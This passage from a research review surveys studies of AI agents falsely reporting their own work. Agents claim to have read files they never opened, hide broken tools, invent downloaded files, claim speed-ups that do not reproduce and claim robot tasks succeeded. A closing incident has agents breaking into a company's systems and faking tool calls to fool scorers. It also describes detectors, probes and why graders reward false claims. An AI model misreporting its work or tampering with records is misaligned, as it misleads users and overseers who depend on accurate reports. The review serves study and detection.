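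They describe 37.24% as a result for their sample rather than an estimate for all such reports. They took one report per conversation, so each report from a long conversation was less likely to be included. They left a claim unresolved when the records didn't show whether it was true, but still counted the report in the total, so the percentage may be too low.

### The cost of a false report, and a detector

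Dealing with a false report took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded work by the agent. The medians were three messages and 5.6 minutes, lower than the averages because a few cases took much longer. One case in ten took more than 32 minutes. These times exclude the gaps before the user's next message, when the user may have been reading or testing. They include unfinished work that the agent completed after the objection, some of which would have been necessary even if the first report had been honest.

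Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in other conversations. The figure was still 30.71% without the messages in which users first challenged the report. A bug can annoy a user even when the report about it is accurate, so the false claims may not account for the whole difference.

The researchers also built a detector, FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the record of the work. The types of error found in the admitted cases guide its checks. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same report and record and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

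| | Simple request | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found, out of 484 | 289 | 421 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 78 | 42 |
| Average F1 for the two kinds of claim | 80.42% | 93.06% |

FaithDetector found 87% of the unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged 2% of the faithful ones. In 2025, Zhang, Liu and colleagues had tested six open models on commit messages. Those models caught a similar share of the false messages but wrongly flagged 36% of the accurate ones. The tasks differ, and FaithDetector used a much newer model and had the full record of commands, while the six models had only a diff.

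In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down, but the code loaded them when the user pressed a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught the difference, and the baseline did not. In one of its false alarms, FaithDetector flagged a claim that an installation command had created a certain file. The command normally creates that file and had succeeded, but the agent had not checked for the file afterwards.

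The results may somewhat overstate how well the methods work. The scoring covered only claims the researchers had labelled, so a false alarm about any other statement did not count against either method. The researchers also warn that their labels may share errors with the detector. The method also depends on a detailed record of the agent's work, which a reviewer of a pull request often doesn't have.

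### Re-running claimed speed-ups

In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1,262 pull requests in which agents tried to make software faster or less wasteful. To test the agents' claims, they tried to re-run 30 rejected pull requests whose descriptions reported a measured improvement. They could run 23, using the same workload on the code before and after each fix.

If a fix claimed to make a program *c* times as fast and the new measurement showed *m* times, they counted the claim as reproduced when

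m − 1 ≥ ½ (c − 1)

A program that was supposed to become twice as fast, for example, had to become at least 1.5 times as fast. By this generous standard, 6 of the 23 claims held up and 4 partly held up. The other 13 failed: 6 fixes made the program slower, 5 made no measurable difference, 1 crashed, and 1 did not contain the change it described.

The fix without the described change was for a project called cosh. The agent wrote that it had reordered certain operations, but the submitted code did not include the new order. The program still ran 1.95 times as fast, so a speed test alone would have seemed to support the description. One of the five fixes that made no difference, for a project called softmaple, had the same problem. The agent claimed to have split the program into smaller pieces for loading, but the diff did not contain that change, and the finished program was byte-for-byte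 identical to the old one.

Two of 23 is not a reliable estimate of how common missing changes are, because the sample was small and came only from rejected pull requests. For 16 of the 23, the agent that ran the tests also had to devise the workload, so some of the fixes might perform better in the situations they were meant for. The workload does not affect whether a change is missing, though, and anyone who compared the description with the diff would have found both cases.

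Accepted fixes can fail in similar ways. One was supposed to stop an audio program, wavesurfer.js, from repeating a calculation whenever the user zoomed in. The new code compared the audio with a stored copy but never stored one, so the program still repeated the calculation each time it drew from decoded audio. The project's owner, who had used Codex to write the fix, merged it after four minutes without commenting.

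Qi and colleagues also re-ran 30 merged fixes under a stricter procedure, with 12 runs of each version at three workload sizes. Of these fixes, 18 brought an improvement and reached the claimed figure if there was one, three fell short of their claim, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. They warn against comparing these results with those for the rejected fixes, because they chose and tested the two groups differently.

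The tests that came with the merged fixes were little help in checking the claims. In 17 of the 28 cases where they could run on the old code, they passed there too, so passing them did not show that anything had improved. In a rejected fix for the rsbuild project, the agent's new test required a function to finish within 100 milliseconds, but the old version already took about 0.04 milliseconds.

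Reviewers asked for a measurement in only 3% of the rejected pull requests. One reviewer asked Copilot what its change would save in practice, and the agent replied that the gains were "much smaller than initially described". The project closed the pull request within hours.

### What users notice

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities about AI tools. They used a model to identify 4,367 posts that described an agent failing to carry out a task as the user expected. These posts described 6,623 separate failures.

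In 679 of these failures (10.3%), the agent had misrepresented its own actions, the fourth most common of 23 categories. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting otherwise. The agent had defined a function there but never called it. As with the missing tooltip, someone searching for the function's name could have concluded that the work was complete.

The 10.3% is a share of failures reported on Reddit, and people are more likely to post about unusual or frustrating experiences. To check how well the posts reflect users' experience, the researchers described typical failures to 73 regular users of agents and asked whether they had encountered them. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no correlation (0.03) with how many participants had experienced it. The posts are therefore better evidence that a failure occurs than of how often it occurs.

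The participants rated misrepresented actions as more serious and harder to notice than the average failure. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, but the result fits the conversation records, in which users often learned of a false report only when they tried the software.

### Why 1.7% and 37.24% do not contradict each other

The work-report study found problems in 37.24% of reports, compared with 1.7% in the pull-request study, but the two studies measured different things.

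| | 1.7% | 37.24% |
|---|---|---|
| **Unit** | One pull request, with a single score for its title and description | One work report, which counts if any of its claims is unfaithful |
| **Definition** | Poor overall fit between description and diff | A false or unsupported claim about the work, its results or their causes |
| **Sample** | 23,247 closed pull requests by five agents in popular public projects | 435 reports from conversations that developers chose to publish |
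| **Detection** | A formula with three signals, which missed 19 of 42 misaligned cases | Researchers who compared claims with the conversation and the record of commands and edits |

The unit alone makes a large difference, because a report with more claims has more chances to contain a false one. In the detector's evaluation, which covered most of the same reports, each report averaged nearly six claims, and about one claim in five was unfaithful. A report with five accurate claims and one false one still counts towards the 37.24%, but a pull request with the same mixture could easily get a high score.

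The definitions only partly overlap. The pull-request score can flag a description that is accurate but too short, which the work-report study would not count as unfaithful. The work-report study counts unsupported explanations and exaggerated test results, many of which the score would miss. In the database example, the agent changed source code and described a bug fix, possibly at a suitable length, so it would probably have passed all three parts of the formula even though the tables still did not exist.

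The samples also contain different agents. Claude Code wrote fewer than 1% of the pull requests, but in the conversations that the work reports came from, Claude models produced about 95% of the responses that name a model. So the contrast can't show whether agents report less accurately in conversation than in pull requests. To find out, researchers would have to apply the same claim-by-claim check to both kinds of text from the same agents.

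Neither percentage is a rate of false fix claims. To calculate that rate, we would need to know how many times an agent claimed to have fixed a problem that a user or reviewer had pointed out, and how many of those claims were false, but neither study reports this.

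## Controlled tests of agents' reports about their own work

In records of real projects, researchers find a false report only if a user objects, an automatic score flags it, or someone reconstructs the work afterwards. In a controlled test, they choose the task and record every command, so they can check the agent's report against what it did. They can also give many agents the same task and vary one condition at a time.

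### Claims to have read every file

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents read all the files a user asks them to review, and what they report if they do not. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, appeared in September and has five tasks. In each, the agent must write a one-page brief and state how it scoped its review. The researchers planted defects in the files.

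| Task | Files | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores and returns full card numbers |
| Review of infrastructure code | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm has its response switched off |
| Decision on releasing payments software | 221 | 4 | A batch operation checks permission only for the first account |
| Vetting of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
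| Planning from a software team's backlog | 519 | 3 | A backup job reports success while failing |

Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks. The eight proprietary models ran in their companies' own command-line tools. All the files for a task fit in each of these models' context windows, so lack of space can't explain why they left files unread.

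A program measured coverage from the tool calls. For each file, it found the lines that appear in no other file, and it counted the file as *touched* if at least one of those lines appeared in a tool's output. Lines read by subagents (helper agents to which the main agent delegates work) also counted, but a file name in a directory listing did not. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, then received the agent's report and the list of untouched files and sorted the incomplete reviews into three categories:

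- **Admission:** the report discloses that coverage was incomplete. Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and called a group of unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you".
- **Omission:** the report leaves out the gap without claiming full coverage. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had not opened 85 of them.
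- **Explicit overclaim:** the report claims a full reading that did not happen. Claude Sonnet 5 claimed to have read all 240 proofs in full after opening one.

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). The reports from those incomplete runs included 409 explicit overclaims and 213 omissions. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds misleading, so agents gave misleading reports in 80.4% of incomplete runs, or 54.6% of all runs.

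| Model | All files touched | Admission | Omission | Explicit overclaim | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 82.7% |
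| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96.2% |

(The middle columns are numbers of runs, out of 40 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 100 for every other model.)

Grok 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 have almost the same share of misleading reports, but most of Grok's left something out, while nearly all of Fable's made a false statement. If only false statements count, Grok has the lowest rate of all the models, at 9.8% of its incomplete runs, and Fable has one of the highest, at 73.6%.

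The judge gave the same verdict all eight times for 91.1% of the incomplete runs, and most of its disagreements with itself were between omission and overclaim. This shows that the judge is consistent, but its verdicts could still be wrong. The coverage measure is also lenient towards the agents. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol claimed to have read all 240 proofs when only 57% of their lines had appeared in its tool output. This did not count as an overclaim because it had touched every file. But the researchers designed the tasks to be demanding, partly because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates don't apply to agents' work in general.

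OverclaimBench tests agents' claims about reading. The agents receive no criticism of a draft and have nothing to fix, so the 67.9% and 80.4% figures don't measure how often agents falsely claim to have fixed something.

### Missed defects and delegation

Reports with explicit overclaims missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for reviews that had touched every file. Reports that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, so the false claim did not cause the difference. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when the relevant lines had appeared in their tool output and 1.8% when they had not. The type of task also matters, since admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. An admission still warns the user that the review may have missed something. In one release check, Claude Opus 5 claimed to have read all 221 modules, "not a sample", but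 it had left 46 unopened, including the one that contained the only defect it missed.

In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents. Requiring them reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, so delegation did not make agents more likely to admit the gaps that remained. Misleading reports still fell from 46.0% to 30.5% of all runs because more reviews were complete.

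### Broken tools and missing files

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, December 2025) tested what agents report when they can't finish the work, whereas agents in OverclaimBench could have finished it. The researchers ran 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on 200 tasks, each with one of five obstacles, and GPT-5 judged whether the final answer disclosed the problem.

| Obstacle | Problem not disclosed, average | Lowest | Highest |
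|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool is broken | 62.5% | 27.5% (GPT-4.1) | 97.5% (Kimi K2) |
| The file does not contain the answer | 76.4% | 55.0% (Llama 3.1 405B) | 90.0% (Kimi K2) |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | 53.6% | 2.5% (Llama 3.1 405B) | 90.0% (GLM-4.5) |
| There is no download tool | 72.0% | 30.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 97.5% (two models) |
| The file to download does not exist | 60.7% | 0% (GPT-5) | 82.5% (DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus) |

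For the unreadable file, the figures count only answers that also matched the contents of the similar file. In the two download tasks, agents sometimes wrote a file themselves and saved it under the requested name. In 22.3% of cases when the download tool was missing and 45.0% when the file did not exist, they did this without any hint that the content was invented.

Many of the tasks with a broken tool or an uninformative file required a fixed answer format, such as one option from a list, which left no obvious place to mention that a file would not open. When the researchers removed this requirement for three models, the rate of undisclosed problems fell by 22.5 to 40 percentage points but remained at 47.5–72.5%. In a separate test, an explicit instruction not to guess and to report anything unusual lowered the rate from 63.8–83.3% to 25–50% for the same models. Users can therefore prevent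 many of these omissions by choosing an answer format that lets the model mention problems and by asking it to report them.

### A formal definition

Guo and colleagues call this behaviour deception, although their definition compares only the report with the record. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, published in October, adopted the comparison and dropped the word, because a record of actions cannot establish intent. They use two judgements, each either 0 or 1:

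- E = 1 if the record supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task as required.
- C = 1 if the final report claims or strongly implies that it did.

A report is faithful if E = C, and a false completion report is one where

E < C

which is possible only if E is 0 and C is 1. The reverse case, a completed task without a claim of completion, is outside the definition. To apply it to a revision, E would be 1 only if the flagged problem was gone, and E < C would then describe a false fix claim.

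Because of the words "as required", a correct answer counts as a false completion report if it came from a substitute source that the agent didn't disclose. A wrong answer counts as faithful if the agent says it is a guess. Returning "not found" is an honest way to signal failure, but returning 0 is not if a user could mistake it for a calculated result.

### Detecting false reports from activations

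Xu and colleagues then tried to detect false completion reports from a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They collected 3,210 runs by three small open models, using the five obstacles from the 2025 experiments and four kinds of solvable task. People labelled the reports on the impossible tasks. The final set has 940 false completion reports, 839 honest reports of failure and 1,431 real successes.

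At every step of a run, the researchers recorded the activations at the last token of the input, before the model wrote anything for that step. They joined three parts into one vector **z**: the activations from the first step, a weighted average from the two or three steps before the last, and those from the last step. A *probe*, here a simple logistic regression, then estimated the risk of a false report:

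p = σ(**w** · **z** + b)

The weights **w** and the constant b come from training on labelled runs, and σ converts the sum into a probability p. The probe raises an alarm when p is above 0.5.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Best F1 of a judge model | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 73.0% | 87.5% | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77.9% | 83.1% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 75.2% | 83.6% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.93 |

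AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen false report gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen faithful one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The judges were GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V3.2, which are much weaker than the GPT-6 Astra model behind FaithDetector. The comparison therefore does not show that probes beat the best available judges. The probe's clearer advantage is speed. Once the activations are available, it takes less than 0.2 milliseconds and can run while the agent is still working.

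Part of the probe's accuracy may come from signs that the task is going badly. Every false report in the data comes from an impossible task, and most of the faithful reports come from solvable tasks. Based on the dataset's counts, a detector that simply flagged every impossible task would reach an F1 of about 0.69 and an AUC of about 0.82. The probe does better than this, so it also separates some false reports from honest reports of failure.

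The researchers also discarded runs in which an agent failed a solvable task. The data therefore exclude the situation closest to a false claim of repair, in which an agent could have done the work, got it wrong and reported success.

The probe did not always transfer to new kinds of task. For Qwen3 8B, its AUC was 0.90 on PDF tasks that were absent from training but 0.50 on web-search tasks, no better than chance. A small number of labelled web examples raised the web-search AUC to 0.84. As with the commit-message detectors, most alarms would be wrong if false reports were rare. If 5% of reports were false, only about one in four alarms from the Qwen3 14B probe would be correct, given its measured error rates. Each model needs its own probe, and outsiders can't build one if the company keeps the model's activations private.

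Xu and colleagues also used the probe's alarms to make agents check their records before continuing or reporting. When Qwen3 8B was prompted not to give up, these checks cut false reports from 80.9% to 19.7% of valid runs. A prompt asking for honesty lowered the rate to 33.1% without the probe and to 9.8% with it. The tests used only impossible tasks, so they don't show whether the checks would also make agents doubt work they had completed correctly.

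### Success claims in robot control

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that write code to control a simulated two-armed robot. The 25 tasks include stacking bowls and opening a microwave. An agent can end an attempt by calling a function named `done` and stating whether it succeeded. A hidden program checks the outcome, and the agent never sees the result of that check.

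Nine combinations of model and software made 675 attempts, of which 491 failed. In 345 of the failures the agent made no claim, in most cases because it had run out of permitted actions or time. Of the 146 failed attempts that did end with a claim, 74 ended with a false claim of success. The rates varied widely:

| Agent | Failed attempts | Admitted failure | Claimed success | No claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
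| GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI | 20 | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 in the researchers' software | 38 | 14 | 13 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 41 | 12 | 11 | 18 |

Almost all the wrong claims were claims of success, and agents wrongly reported failure only twice in the whole study. This need not mean that agents tend to exaggerate. An agent that judges its attempt a failure may keep trying until it runs out of actions, and so never make a claim. Attempts that the agent judged successful would then be overrepresented among those that end with a claim.

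### Figures from system cards

In one Anthropic evaluation, a model is asked to summarise a coding session in which tests failed and some features were never built. According to Digital Applied (2026), the summaries were dishonest 65.2% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. It attributes these figures to Anthropic's June 2026 *system card*, a published report on a model's abilities and safety test results.

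Fable 5's 4.6% and its 75.5% in OverclaimBench come from tests that are not comparable. One difference that may matter is that a failed test leaves an error message that a model can repeat in its summary, whereas an unread file leaves no such record. A model can therefore be good at reporting visible failures and still overstate how much it has read.

Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding work. This confirms that the behaviour occurs but doesn't show how often. A later card from Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models". That finding concerns cases where the model is prompted to assert something false, which is a different problem from claiming, unprompted, to have finished.

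### Why agents make false reports

One explanation for a false report is that the model's estimate of what it has done is wrong. This is plausible for the robot tasks, where the agent has to judge from camera images and sensor readings whether a bowl is in the right place. Delegation can have the same effect. In a passage that Smyth and colleagues quote, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

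An agent may also infer too much from a partial check, for instance by treating 221 modules as reviewed because they compiled without an error. Smyth and colleagues saw something similar when they gave a model a single faulty proof to check. In some reports, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, certified the proof and claimed to have checked it line by line. The researchers suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of verifying the text.

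The third explanation is training. Rewards that don't depend on whether a draft changed can teach a model to leave it alone, and rewards that don't depend on whether a report is true may similarly fail to discourage false ones. *EnvOpt* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that build training tasks for other models, gives an example. A coding agent had written a task about delivering audio clips, along with the program that scored it. In two recorded attempts, the model being trained tried to deliver the clips without permission, and the tool refused. The model apologised for the error in one attempt, but in the other it claimed to have "prepared and delivered the bundle". In both attempts it later obtained permission and delivered the clips properly, and it earned full reward each time because the scoring program checked the final state and not the conversation.

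This is a single case, and Huang and colleagues do not show that training on the task made false claims more common. Equal rewards give the model no reason to prefer either reply. False claims gain an advantage if the grader relies on the report itself. Suppose an honest admission of failure earns *a*, and a false claim of success earns 1 unless the grader catches it, with probability *d*, in which case it earns nothing. The false claim pays better on average whenever

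1 − d > a

If an admission earns 0.2, the grader has to catch at least 80% of false claims to remove the advantage of making them. False claims keep that advantage when an admission earns nothing, unless the grader catches all of them.

These explanations can also combine. If training never checks how much a model has read, the model may not learn to keep track, and may then report a wrong estimate.

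### Evidence that could separate the explanations

To test whether mistaken belief causes overclaims, researchers could show the agent an accurate list of unread files just before it writes its report. If the overclaims disappeared, the agent had probably lost track of what it had read. If they persisted, mistaken belief could not be the main cause. The alarms used by Xu and colleagues come close to this test, but they also include an instruction to disclose any limitation, so either better information or the instruction could explain the improvement.

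To test whether partial checks lead agents to overclaim, researchers could keep the amount of reading fixed and vary only how reassuring a check looks, for example by having a command print "221 modules processed" in half of the runs. In OverclaimBench, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. This casts doubt on one simple version of the explanation, that most overclaims come from just overlooking the last few files.

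Testing whether rewards contribute to false reports requires a training experiment. Two copies of a model would be trained on the same tasks, the first with a grader given only the final report and the second with a grader also given the record of actions. If the first copy made false reports more often, that would show that the grader's limited information contributed. The closest evidence concerns o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful, and reported fewer such claims after training on impossible tasks with a reward for admitting failure.

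That remedy may not work for tasks that are possible but tedious. The GPT-5.6 models came later, yet 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading. Disclosure also varied within the broken-tool experiments, where GPT-5 always disclosed that a file to download did not exist but failed to disclose a broken file reader in 62.5% of cases.

None of these explanations requires an intention to mislead. Some logs from Guo and colleagues show a search ending in "Dose found: None", followed by an answer that names a specific dose. The model's input contained the evidence against its answer, so a lack of information probably doesn't explain the error. The logs don't show whether the model was trying to deceive or gave a number because the task called for one.

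Tampering with the record is stronger evidence because it has little purpose except to influence whoever checks the work. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. Some agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried ways of altering them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.
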